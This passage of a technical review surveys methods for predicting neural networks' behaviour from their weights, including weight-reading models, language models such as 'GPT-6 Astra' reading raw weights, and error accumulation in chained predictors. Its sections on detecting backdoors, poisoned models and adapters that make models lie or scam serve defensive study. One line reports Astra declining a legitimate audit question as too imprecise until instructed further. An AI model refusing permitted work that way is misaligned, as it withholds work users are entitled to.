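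For 5-by-5 and 10-by-10 matrices, 99.9% of the answers were within 1% of the true product. For models trained on a mixture of sizes from 5 to 10, only 60% of answers were within 1% for square matrices and 20% for rectangular ones. A model trained on one size can learn which positions in the sequence to combine, while a mixture requires a more general procedure. Charton thought high accuracy on mixed sizes would require larger models.

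Multiplying a 10-by-10 matrix by a vector takes about 200 FLOPs, but the transformer takes billions because it processes 330 symbols with millions of parameters. Charton did not suggest using the transformer in practice, and noted that ordinary software is faster, more accurate and better at handling large matrices.

Transformers have an advantage for this task because their attention blocks can multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, so they don't have to approximate products with straight segments. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), for example, sets a transformer's weights by hand to build blocks that multiply matrices. *NLAFormer* (2025) shows that two layers with two attention heads each are enough to multiply a matrix by a vector. Suitable weights therefore exist, and the difficulty is finding them through training.

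### The order of the neurons

Weights are an awkward kind of input because many different sets of weights define the same function. The small network, for instance, computes the same thing if its two neurons trade places:

| | First neuron's input weights | Second neuron's input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Swapped | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 2) |

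The output is a sum of two terms, so their order doesn't matter. But a model that takes the six weights as a list receives (1, −1, 1, 1, 2, −1) in one case and (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 2) in the other.

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function a network computes. This is called permutation symmetry. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, replacing W₁ with PᵀW₁ and W₂ with W₂P leaves the function W₂·ReLU(W₁x) unchanged, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and P and Pᵀ cancel. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion orders, so each of Unterthiner and colleagues' classifiers, which have three layers of 16 filters, has about 10⁴⁰ equivalent versions.

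Networks have other symmetries. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's output. Han and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to all the scores a classifier converts into probabilities doesn't change those probabilities.

One remedy is to train the weight-reading model on reordered copies of each network. Atkinson trained a 400-million-parameter transformer to read part of an image classifier's weights and identify which of 1,000 kinds of object the classifier recognised. At first, the right answer was among the transformer's top ten predictions 47% of the time. Adding up to 400 reordered copies of each classifier raised this to 86%, and the top prediction was right 71% of the time.

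Atkinson then reordered neurons without moving their matching weights in the next layer, which scrambles what the classifier does but preserves the statistics of its weights. A reader that relied only on the classifier's behaviour should have dropped to chance. The reader's performance fell as Atkinson scrambled more layers, but it was still well above chance after the first layer was scrambled. The reader was evidently using both the connections between neurons and simple statistics of the weights.

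Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, built the symmetry into the reader itself. Reordering the target's neurons reorders the numbers inside their reader, called DWSNet, in the same way. One of its simplest operations takes the biases b₁, b₂, … of a layer and replaces each with

a·bᵢ + c·(b₁ + b₂ + …)

where a and c are learned. Because a and c are the same for every neuron, the neurons' order can't affect the result for any one of them. When the question has a single answer, a last step combines the results for all the neurons, and their order disappears.

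In a test on networks that each store an image of a digit, DWSNet correctly identified 85.7% of the digits from the networks' weights. An ordinary network reading the same weights identified 17.6%, or 29.3% when its training data included copies with the neurons reordered. Its score rose to 59.0% when an algorithm first put each network's neurons in a similar order. Navon and colleagues also found DWSNet hard to train on some tasks, which they attributed to the lack of a good way to choose its starting weights.

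*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) represents the target network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections. Software for learning from graphs ignores the order of the nodes, so the same weight-reading model can handle target networks with different numbers of layers and neurons.

### Readers that could imitate a forward pass

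A graph reader works in rounds. In each round, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up and updates its own numbers. A message can depend on the sender's numbers and on the weight of the connection. A forward pass fits this pattern closely:

1. Put the input values in the input nodes.
2. Along each connection, send the sender's value multiplied by the weight.
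3. In each receiving neuron, add up the messages and apply ReLU.
4. Repeat for the next layer.

When the small network's input is (2, 1), the first neuron receives 2 and −1, which add up to 1, and the second receives 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The output node then receives 2 and −3, which add up to −1. A graph reader that has learned to multiply when computing its messages could therefore calculate any output.

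Lim and colleagues proved that models reading weights as a graph can express the forward pass of any feedforward network, provided the graph has a node for every activation. This graph becomes very large for an image network because the network uses the same weights at many positions in the image. They designed a smaller graph for such networks, with one connection per weight, but their proof doesn't cover the smaller graph.

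Navon and colleagues had proved a similar result for DWSNets. For any fixed arrangement of layers, with bounded weights and inputs, some DWSNet approximates the target's output as closely as required. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) extended these results in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*. They showed that the main readers with built-in permutation symmetry can all approximate the same functions of a plain network's weights, except for a transformer-based design, which matches the others if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases. They also proved that these readers can approximate essentially any property that depends only on the function the target computes.

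These theorems show that suitable readers exist, but not that training will find them or how many examples it would take. They also don't show that a reader needs less computation than running the target, since a reader that follows the four steps above is doing the forward pass itself, with a learned substitute for each multiplication. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) warns that a tiny change to the weights can substantially alter a graph reader's output even when the change hardly affects what the target does.

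Researchers still mostly train these readers to predict properties. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, train a reader to predict how similarly two layers in different networks respond to a shared set of inputs. The reader is trained on measured similarities and then needs only the weights that lead up to each layer. Similarity is a more demanding target than accuracy because it depends on what a layer computes, but the output is still one number per pair of layers.

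Size has been another obstacle, because a graph reader needs more computation as the number of weights grows. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) report in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* that, with one exception, earlier readers with built-in symmetry had been applied only to networks with tens of thousands of weights. Their reader merges each layer, attention head or block into a single node after a few rounds, so it can handle image models with up to 86 million weights. They used it to predict properties such as robustness and to choose weights to remove.

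### Readers that run the target

Some readers run the target instead of interpreting its weights. Kahana and colleagues compare this with studying an unknown computer program, where analysts can either read the code or run it. Their reader, ProbeGen, learns a fixed set of inputs, called probes, during training. It feeds these to the target, and a small network answers the question from the outputs. The order of the hidden neurons doesn't affect the outputs, so it is no longer a problem.

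With 128 probes, ProbeGen correctly classified 98.4% of the digits, compared with 92.3% for a graph reader that used only the weights. Kahana and colleagues report that it needs between a thirtieth and a thousandth of the computation of other leading methods. The probes read out less than 20% of each image's pixels, but a person can easily recognise the digit from them.

Training each probe separately worked about as well as using random synthetic inputs. ProbeGen did better by generating all its probes with one shared network. It seems to predict a classifier's accuracy largely from how confident the classifier's outputs are, and a version that used only a measure of confidence did nearly as well.

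In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) applied probes to a single hidden layer by multiplying them by its weight matrix. They also showed that a reader's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the target networks share a common origin. In one test, a simple reader of the raw weights had to predict which 25 of 50 classes an image classifier had learned. It was right 84.4% of the time when all the classifiers had started from the same briefly trained network, but only 50.2%, no better than guessing, when each had started from its own random weights.

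Probe-based readers run the target network on the probes, so they don't predict its outputs on those inputs in the sense used here. One experiment did use probes to predict outputs on other inputs. In *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) trained 1,000 small networks that process sequences, some of which generated strings in simple artificial languages. In one language, for example, every string has n a's, then n+1 b's, n−1 c's and n+2 d's. An encoder summarised each network in 16 numbers, and a second network, the emulator, had to reproduce the original's outputs from that summary.

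Herrmann and colleagues compared four encoders that read a network's weights against two that ran the network on probe inputs. On the language networks, the emulation error was 0.043 to 0.051 for the weight-reading encoders, 0.023 with fixed probes, and 0.015 with probes that depended on the network's earlier outputs. Only the last encoder produced emulators that performed about as well as the original networks.

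Sixteen numbers were enough, though they can't hold the more than 12,000 weights of such a network, because the targets came from a family of only 216 languages. The encoder mainly had to identify the language and how well the network had learned it, and the emulator could supply the rest from its own training. This kind of prediction is useful, but it wouldn't work for a network unlike those trained on these languages. Even within the family, identifying the language from the weights was harder than identifying it by running the network on a few inputs.

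### Weight Oracles

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to teach a language model to do the multiplications that a target network would do. The targets were tiny transformers that read four tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and chose one of ten classes. Each had one layer, with two attention heads and an MLP block of 16 neurons, and represented each token with eight numbers. The language model received about 2,000 weights from each target.

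The model that read the weights was Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. A learned layer converted each row of a weight matrix, 8 or 16 numbers long, into the 2,048 numbers that Qwen uses to represent a token, and added a label for the matrix the row came from. Qwen then processed the rows as if they were tokens of text. Every training step used new weights, so memorising a particular target did not help.

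Training began with random matrices. Given a 10-by-8 matrix W and a list h of eight numbers, Qwen had to identify which of the ten entries of Wh was the largest. Its accuracy stayed near chance, 10%, for about 2,000 steps, then jumped to about 92% around step 2,200, after some 280,000 examples. The jump never occurred without labels to distinguish the weights from the numbers in h. Cutting the learning rate to a third also prevented it.

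Kabra and colleagues call this jump grokking, a term that usually describes a network that memorises its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later. Here the examples were always new, so Qwen had nothing to memorise, and the jump shows only that it learned the skill suddenly.

Next, they asked Qwen to calculate the output of a whole MLP block in one pass:

h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h)

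GELU is a smoother version of ReLU. Accuracy stopped improving at 45%, compared with 10% for guessing. The block adds its result to its own input, h, so h alone contains a good deal of information about the answer. A classifier that used h and ignored the MLP weights scored 45.1%. Qwen had apparently learned to predict from h in the same way and never learned to use the matrices.

Kabra and colleagues conclude that Qwen couldn't learn to chain several multiplications in a single pass. That may be true, but the experiment is hard to interpret because h was added to the output Qwen had to predict, which gave it a shortcut. Training Qwen to predict only W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h) would be a cleaner test.

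They got past the plateau by splitting the calculation into five Qwen passes, each multiplying by one weight matrix. Ordinary code rescales the numbers, adds the biases, applies GELU, adds each block's input to its result and passes everything to the next step. It also does the matrix multiplication that produces the attention block's output.

Qwen learned its part in four stages:

1. Find the largest entry of Wh for random matrices.
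2. Predict every entry of Wh.
3. Do the same for the three matrices that prepare an attention block's inputs.
4. Work with the weights of real trained transformers.

The skill carried over well to the last stage, where accuracy started between 88% and 93%. The finished system reached 99.0% on transformers it had not seen. These scores are for choosing among ten classes, so they don't measure how accurate the individual products were. Small errors would also have more chances to build up in a deeper target.

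By the test in the first section, the system runs the target rather than predicting it. It carries out the same operations in the same order, one input at a time, and does not describe what the target does. It is also slightly less accurate than a forward pass and uses far more compute. Qwen uses about 6 billion FLOPs per token, so five passes take at least 30 billion, while the target takes roughly 16,000.

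Kabra and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could learn to work with weights at all. They weren't trying to save computation, and they point out that Wh is trivial to calculate. Their results show that a model can learn this, given a trained input layer and hundreds of thousands of examples, which is very different from giving an untrained model the weights as text. They expect feeding in complete weight matrices to become impractical for targets with more than a few million weights.

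In a second phase, the researchers trained a reader of the same kind to answer questions about unusual features of the weights, and used its answers to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. On target networks with about 2,000 weights, the reader's AUROC was 0.93 for one type of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four types. AUROC is the chance that the reader rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

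When this reader was first trained to simulate forward passes, its overall score was 0.73 instead of 0.81. Kabra and colleagues think this is because most of the questions were about statistics of the weights, which a reader can assess without knowing how to multiply by them.

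## General-purpose language models given raw weights

Every weight reader in the previous section needed training on many example networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post of 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, could read some small networks without such training. They put a network's weights into the prompt as plain text and asked the model what the network had learned to do.

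Some researchers use the term "weight-space programming" to mean having a general-purpose language model read, edit or write another network's weights directly, without gradient descent (the usual training method).

### What Astra identified

Four of the networks, each with 17,253 weights, played simple video games (Breakout, Freeway, Pong and Pac-Man), and Astra named all four games. It also named the shapes that three small image generators produced and the language that a tiny transformer had learned. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, points out that the grading for games and shapes only checked for a keyword in a free-text answer. Astra also tried to draw the three shapes but got them all wrong, because it drew outlines and the generators' shapes were filled in.

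Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, reports that Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear. It could tell once it was allowed to inspect the models' attention patterns, which record how much each word in a text draws on the others. Getting these patterns requires running at least part of the model on some text.

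### What the rules allowed

A language model given a network's raw weights has to predict what the network computes only if it must answer from the numbers alone, because multiplying the matrices in a code tool amounts to running the network. The MIT post included experiments of both kinds, and Matthew Honnibal criticised it for describing all of them as "native" reading. By Honnibal's count, only three experiments used raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model also used Python, so Astra probably had it for the sycophancy test, which it failed anyway.

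The follow-up studies mostly tested these conditions separately. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original tests at the Alan Turing Institute and added new ones. Ahmed tested image classifiers and Crayton tested networks that play repeated games, both without tools. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested Astra on simulated medical networks, with and without a calculator. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark that allows numerical analysis of the weights but bars forward passes on its reading tasks.

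| Allowed | Study | Target networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers alone | Takehi and colleagues | Game players, 17,253 weights | 4 of 4 games named |
| Numbers alone | Goworek and colleagues | The same | 12 of 12 for each of two language models |
| Numbers alone | Ahmed | Image classifiers, about 125,000 weights | Familiar photo set named, most others mistaken |
| Numbers alone | Crayton | Repeated-game players, 1,218 weights | 528 of 540 actions correct |
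| Numbers alone | Liu and Yang | Medical networks, 353 to 3,457 weights | 12 of 12 planted relationships in the smallest, 4 of 6 in the largest |
| Code, no forward passes | Marasini and colleagues | Ten reading tasks on various networks | Best average score 0.93 out of 1 |
| Code, no forward passes | Goworek and colleagues | A Breakout player written by Astra | Same move in all 49,189 positions tested |
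| Code and forward passes | Liu and Yang | Medical networks, 353 to 38,401 weights | 27 of 27 planted relationships |
| Forward passes, weights hidden | Liu and Yang | Medical networks, 3,457 and 38,401 weights | 12 of 12 planted relationships |

However, the rules don't settle whether a model predicted an output or computed it. A model without tools can still work through the multiplications in its written reasoning, while a model with a code tool can study the weights without computing an output. Marasini and colleagues couldn't separate the two cases by capping FLOPs, because a permitted analysis such as a singular value decomposition often takes more FLOPs than a forward pass. Instead, their software traces the arithmetic on the weights and flags sequences that amount to running the network.

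### Naming a game from its first layer

When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from perfect scores to chance. Shuffling preserves summary statistics, so the models must have used the arrangement of the weights.

Most of that arrangement is in the first layer. The input to the game networks is a 10-by-10 grid with five channels, which show the agent, moving objects, rewards, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of these 500 inputs connects to 32 neurons, so the first layer holds 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. The prompt also explains what each channel represents.

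After training, the sizes of these weights show where objects appear. If an object never appears in a cell, the input for that object and cell is always zero, and its weights keep their small starting values. Inputs that are often active end up with larger weights. Sean Goedecke, another critic of the post, showed that a few lines of code can turn the first layer into a heatmap in which people can see Breakout's paddle along the bottom row or Pac-Man's maze.

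Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original tests to find out whether Astra could read more than the map. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. When it read an earlier network that used only six of the holes, it found exactly those six. But it incorrectly inferred that the agent collected moles by stepping on them.

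In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge the ship's bullets. Astra correctly described a descent past moving hazards to a moving target, but it never identified the ship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger in every run. It did better in one of three runs on a shooting game where the agent never leaves the middle row. The "up" and "down" actions had strong weights although the agent never moved up or down, so Astra inferred, with 64% confidence, that they fired shots. It did not infer this in the other two runs.

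These answers describe the game a network was trained on, but they are little help in predicting which move it would choose in a given position. Anyone predicting the Whac-A-Mole network's moves from Astra's description would get the most important action wrong.

Smaller models have some of the same ability. Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on a laptop, could repeat one of the original examples. In a larger test by Goworek and colleagues, the model named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled. A single correct answer can be a lucky guess. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

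### Guessing what an image classifier learned

Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers, which are a harder kind of target. The prompt labelled the inputs only as red, green and blue. These networks reuse their weights across the image, so one forward pass through the standard version takes about 2.9 million multiplications. No model could write those out in a single reply, so Claude had to answer some other way.

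Opus was good at calculations that needed only a few numbers. For example, it worked out from a stored running variance that one network had stopped training after three updates. The variance starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each update, so values near 0.9³, or 0.729, point to three updates.

It also correctly identified CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photos in ten classes, as the training data for two networks. Part of its evidence was a pattern in the last layer that separated four outputs from the other six. In the usual class order, those four are vehicles and the other six are animals.

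Ahmed then renumbered the outputs without otherwise changing the network. Opus found the four vehicle outputs at their new positions but labelled the classes as if they were still in the usual order. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. For example, it labelled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. A reader that had traced the visual features through the network would not have needed to know the order of the classes.

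Less familiar data led to similar mistakes. Opus identified the training data as CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photos of fast food, and mistook Japanese characters for handwritten digits. It described a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos. It correctly found that a green feature in that network favoured output 4, but called the output "frog" instead of "trees".

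Opus reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and sampled the ones between. It sometimes drew wrong conclusions from the samples. For a cat-and-dog classifier, it looked at 10 of the 78 hidden neurons and concluded that the evidence for a class was strongest at the top of the picture, where heads and ears would be. Across all 78 neurons, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows.

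Most of these results come from single runs, and Ahmed didn't test Astra. The input shape may also have encouraged the CIFAR-10 answers, since every network took 32-by-32 images, the size used in CIFAR-10. It can't fully explain those answers, because Opus recognised grey strokes in the networks trained on Japanese characters, even though the prompt described the same input shape.

### Working out the outputs

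Ahmed proposed giving a model one concrete input and asking for the exact output. Crayton did something close to this with much smaller networks, which play a game against an opponent over many rounds. In each round, both players choose one of two actions. The network receives the opponent's last action and stores information from earlier rounds in 32 recurrent neurons.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-sized open model, received the weights and had to give the network's next action after each of 15 histories: the one in which the opponent has not yet moved, and every possible sequence of one, two or three opponent moves. All 15 answers were correct in 34 of 36 replies. The other two replies, both about one network, gave the right list of actions shifted by one place, which accounts for all 12 wrong answers.

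Six of the 36 replies were about networks with shuffled weights, and all six were completely correct. Shuffling ruins a network's strategy, so DeepSeek had none to recognise and must have calculated the outputs.

That counts as running the network by the first section's test. DeepSeek typically wrote several thousand tokens of reasoning, at billions of FLOPs per token, to do what the network does with about 1,200 multiplications per round. The networks were also unusually easy to trace, because a program had built them from simple strategies. The simplest version of a two-state strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, uses only five of the 32 neurons.

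Crayton's second task was closer to prediction. DeepSeek had to recover the network's strategy as a state machine, a short table listing what to do in each state and which state comes next. In 62 of 66 replies, the table matched the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves. These included all 18 replies about networks that had learned their strategies by gradient descent. Such a table takes almost no computation to use, people can read it, and it covers sequences that nobody has worked through. Recovering the table by querying the network was slower. A simple search recovered one of eight strategies with four queries and needed 256 to recover them all, though Crayton notes that better search methods exist.

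DeepSeek was much worse at finding faults. When Crayton changed the network's action in one state, DeepSeek identified the first round that went wrong in 5 of 18 replies and repaired the network in 4. The task also required it to work out what the best strategy would have done, so failure doesn't necessarily mean it misread the weights.

### With and without a calculator

Liu and Yang made the most direct comparison of answers with and without code. Their networks predict the risk of death for simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some of the simulated data contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that starts to rise once a laboratory value passes 6, or that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. The inputs for these relationships were invented, so medical knowledge didn't help.

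Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if it appeared in the formula with the right sign and at least half its true strength. From the raw weights alone, Astra recovered all 12 relationships in networks of 353 weights, five of six at 1,217 weights and four of six at 3,457. At the largest size, its formulas varied widely between runs. Some explained almost 90% of the variation in a network's output, and one did worse than always predicting the average.

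This happened because, according to its replies, Astra couldn't do enough arithmetic to evaluate the network at many points, as it had planned. Instead, it worked out how the output changes near one typical patient and assumed the same slopes held everywhere. The slopes were correct near that patient but didn't capture a threshold elsewhere.

At least on small networks, Astra's answers depended on the function the network computes, not on a familiar pattern of numbers. Liu and Yang reordered the neurons in two networks and reversed the signs of half of them, in a way that changed the weights but not the outputs. Astra found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths.

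With a Python tool that could run the network, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. In 12 of the 39 runs, the tool hid the weights and returned only predictions, and Astra did just as well. Runs without tools took 23 to 62 minutes, while those with the tool took a median of 13 minutes.

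Liu and Yang conclude that computation matters and access to the weights does not. Their conclusion is convincing for their networks, which have at most 20 inputs and respond fairly smoothly to them, so a moderate number of queries reveals most of what they do. It probably wouldn't hold for a network with a backdoor, because random queries would almost certainly miss the backdoor, but the weights might contain some trace of it.

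Their audit test was a mild version of this problem. They trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. Astra found the group in all six runs with the tool, again whether or not it had the weights. A short script found the group in under a second, though it placed the age boundary at 70 and its designers knew what kind of group to look for.

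Given only the weights, Astra at first declined to answer in all three runs, saying the question was too imprecise to have an answer. After Liu and Yang added an instruction to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it found the group in two of three runs. A language model's failure on a task like this may therefore be partly due to how the prompt is worded.

### Code without forward passes

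WeightBench lets a model analyse a network's weights with code but not run the network. Its ten reading tasks include naming the game or control problem a network was trained on, finding the attention heads that copy earlier text, and comparing weights before and after further training to infer what the network learned. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.93 on these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74, and DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.47. These scores are lower bounds because any run the software flags for a possible rule violation counts as zero until someone reviews it.

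A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a model can tell if an edit is impossible because the network never learned the skill, or only difficult because something blocks it. The Claude models scored about 0.5 there, the same as random guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26.

Goworek and colleagues obtained a more complete prediction for a network that Astra had written itself. They gave Astra and Opus 5.5 the network, a Breakout player with 20,486 weights, and the game's rules, and asked each model to translate the network into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run any layer or simulate the game. Both programs matched the network's move in all 49,189 positions tested. The code also shows that the network tracks the ball, predicts where it will land and moves the paddle there, while ignoring the bricks.

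This prediction is exact, and it takes less compute and is easier to read than the original network. But only 815 of the network's weights were nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer did anything, whereas a network trained to play the game uses nearly all its weights. Andreas Maier, a third critic, argued that when a language model writes a network, it is compiling a program that it has already designed. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about 21 transformers written for language tasks, in which 99% of the weights were exactly zero. Translating such a network back into code recovers the program it was compiled from, but a trained network may not contain a program to recover.

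### Looking for hidden behaviour

In the hardest test by Goworek and colleagues, Astra had to find which of two language models was poisoned from their weights, without running any code. The poisoned model had learned to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra could open both models' files, but each model had 190 million parameters, far too many to read in full.

Astra picked the right model in all ten runs when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training. It based its choice on some rare tokens whose weights had been trained in one model but looked untouched in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. When the poisoning came only at the end of training, Astra was right in seven of ten runs, which could easily be luck.

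Astra also had to choose one adapter from each pair it was given, where an adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. In 23 of 32 cases, it picked the one that made the model lie or run a scam. It did no better than guessing when the adapter made the model misbehave only after a keyword. Astra never found a trigger or described the harmful behaviour, so it could sometimes tell that a model was unusual but could not predict what the model would do.

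### The dispute over the original claims

Much of the attention in November went to an edit that seemed to require understanding. Astra had Python and up to 50 rounds of forward passes to find it, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report. The edit changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Qwen had often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and the edit weakened a signal that kept the loop going.

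An edit found with that much feedback is weak evidence that Astra read the weights, because Astra could have tried changes until one worked. Liu and Yang cite an analysis by C. Singh in which reading the raw weights helped little in predicting an edit's effects. The original paper interprets the improvement modestly, saying that such edits can remove an obstacle to a skill but do not necessarily create the skill.

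Goedecke mainly objected that the reading isn't superhuman, since a person with a heatmap can do much of it. Goworek and colleagues accept this but don't think it matters much. Interpretability research produces far more material than people can inspect, so a model that does routine inspection moderately well would still be useful. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called the post "a cool paper" and saw it as Astra doing old-fashioned interpretability research rather than anything mysterious. Nanda's description fits the experiments with code better than those without it.

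Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra probably learned these skills from earlier experiments by people. The timing gives this some support, since Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right. Astra also divides text into tokens exactly as OpenAI's older models do, which suggests that OpenAI trained an existing base model further to build it. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from that later training, perhaps from practice on long coding tasks.

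## Chaining component predictions into a prediction of the whole network

A predictor that fails on a whole network may still succeed on one component at a time. The language model that Kabra and colleagues trained to read weights, for example, got past its 45% plateau once it had to multiply by only one matrix per pass. Compositional estimation does the same with predictions. One predictor estimates the first component's output from the network's input, the next takes that estimate as its own input, and so on to the end of the network. (Some methods pass on whole distributions of values instead of the values for one input, which is the subject of the next section.)

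### How errors add up

Suppose each layer's predictor has a relative squared error of e² when its input is correct. In a chain, its input also contains errors from the earlier predictors. If those errors keep the same relative size as they pass through a layer, and the layer's new error is independent of them, the mean squared errors add, so the total after L layers is about L·e². With the 0.39% minimum for a random matrix at 4 bits per weight, 32 layers would give 12.5%. Bringing the total back down to 0.39% would take 2.5 more bits per weight.

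If each layer instead multiplies the inherited squared error by a factor a, the error after k layers is

E(k) = a·E(k−1) + e²

and the total after L layers is e²·(a^L − 1)/(a − 1). Small changes in a make a large difference over 32 layers.

Errors may also be correlated. If a is 1 and the errors from every pair of layers have a correlation of ρ, the total is L·e²·(1 + (L − 1)ρ). Here are the totals for 32 layers with an error of 0.39% each:

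| Inherited squared error at each layer | Correlation between layers' errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by a tenth | 0 | 3.8% |
| Stays the same | 0 | 12.5% |
| Grows by a tenth | 0 | 79% |
| Stays the same | 0.1 | 51% |
| Stays the same | 1 | 400% |

A factor of 1 is a reasonable first guess for a ReLU layer with random weights, because the matrix scales the signal and the error about equally and ReLU removes about half of each. The factor for an individual layer can be very different. In the small network from the first section, the neurons output 1 and 3 when the input is (2, 1). If we predict 1.1 and 2.9, the relative squared error is 0.2%. But the next step doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which gives −0.7 instead of −1, an error of 9%. The subtraction cancels most of the signal but adds the two errors together. Predicting 1.1 and 3.1, which also has an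 error of 0.2%, would have led to an error of only 1% after this step.

Errors are likely to be correlated when all the predictors have the same bias. For instance, predictors trained to minimise squared error tend to underestimate large values. Suppose every predictor in a 32-layer ReLU network returns exactly 99% of the true output. The relative squared error per layer is 0.01%, and independent errors of that size would total 0.32%. But the shortfalls compound, so the final output is about 28% too small and the relative squared error is 7.6%.

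Some steps are either right or wrong, such as picking the largest entry of a list. If each of 32 steps is 99% accurate, mistakes are independent, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, the chain is right 0.99³², or 72%, of the time. If all the steps fail on the same 1% of inputs, the chain is right 99% of the time, and if no two steps fail on the same input, it is right 68% of the time. The chain can also be more accurate than these figures because a later step may ignore an earlier mistake.

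### Predictors that receive other predictions

The formulas also assume that a predictor is as accurate on slightly wrong inputs as on correct ones. Learned predictors often aren't, because they are trained on true activations but receive other predictors' outputs when chained.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured how much this matters. They replaced all four MLP blocks of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model with transcoders, the wide, sparsely active stand-ins that Paulo and Belrose used in their rewriting experiment. During training, some sets of transcoders received the original model's activations, and others received the outputs of the earlier transcoders. Both kinds learned to match the original model's final word probabilities. The table gives the increase in the model's loss, which was 2.71 before the replacement.

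| Inputs during training | Tested on true inputs | Tested in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| True activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Outputs of the chain | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

An increase of 0.18 raises perplexity by about 20%, while an increase of 3 multiplies it by 20. The good score in the top row also has little to do with prediction, because getting the true inputs requires running the original model.

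Drifting inputs probably don't explain all of the damage. The transcoders in the top row were trained together, only on their joint effect on the final output, so nothing made each one match its own block. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also reports results for transcoders trained one at a time, with the other three blocks left in place. Replacing a single block with one of these raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. The second increase is a little over four times the first, so here the errors were roughly additive.

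Training all the predictors in the chain together is the obvious remedy, and it gave the best result for the chain, 0.32. But the predictors then learn to compensate for each other's mistakes and no longer predict their own blocks, so nobody can move one to another chain or study it to find out what the original block does.

*ReSAE* (2026) keeps the predictors separate and tries to make their inputs more like those they were trained on. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a vector of activations from a small number of active features. A linear function predicts each later layer's activations from the earlier reconstructed layer, and the later layer's autoencoder handles only the part that the function doesn't predict. If an earlier mistake shifts the later activations in the way this function predicts, subtracting the function's output removes the shift, but mistakes that spread nonlinearly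 remain.

Another remedy is to restart the chain occasionally from true activations. With the true activations at layer 24 of 32, only the last eight layers' errors count, and the total error under the simplest formula falls from 12.5% to 3.1%. But getting those activations requires running the first 24 layers, so the predictors save work only on the last eight. Systems such as Deja Vu make a weaker correction by computing the selected neurons exactly from the inputs they receive, which leaves any errors from earlier layers uncorrected.

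### Replacing every MLP block in a language model

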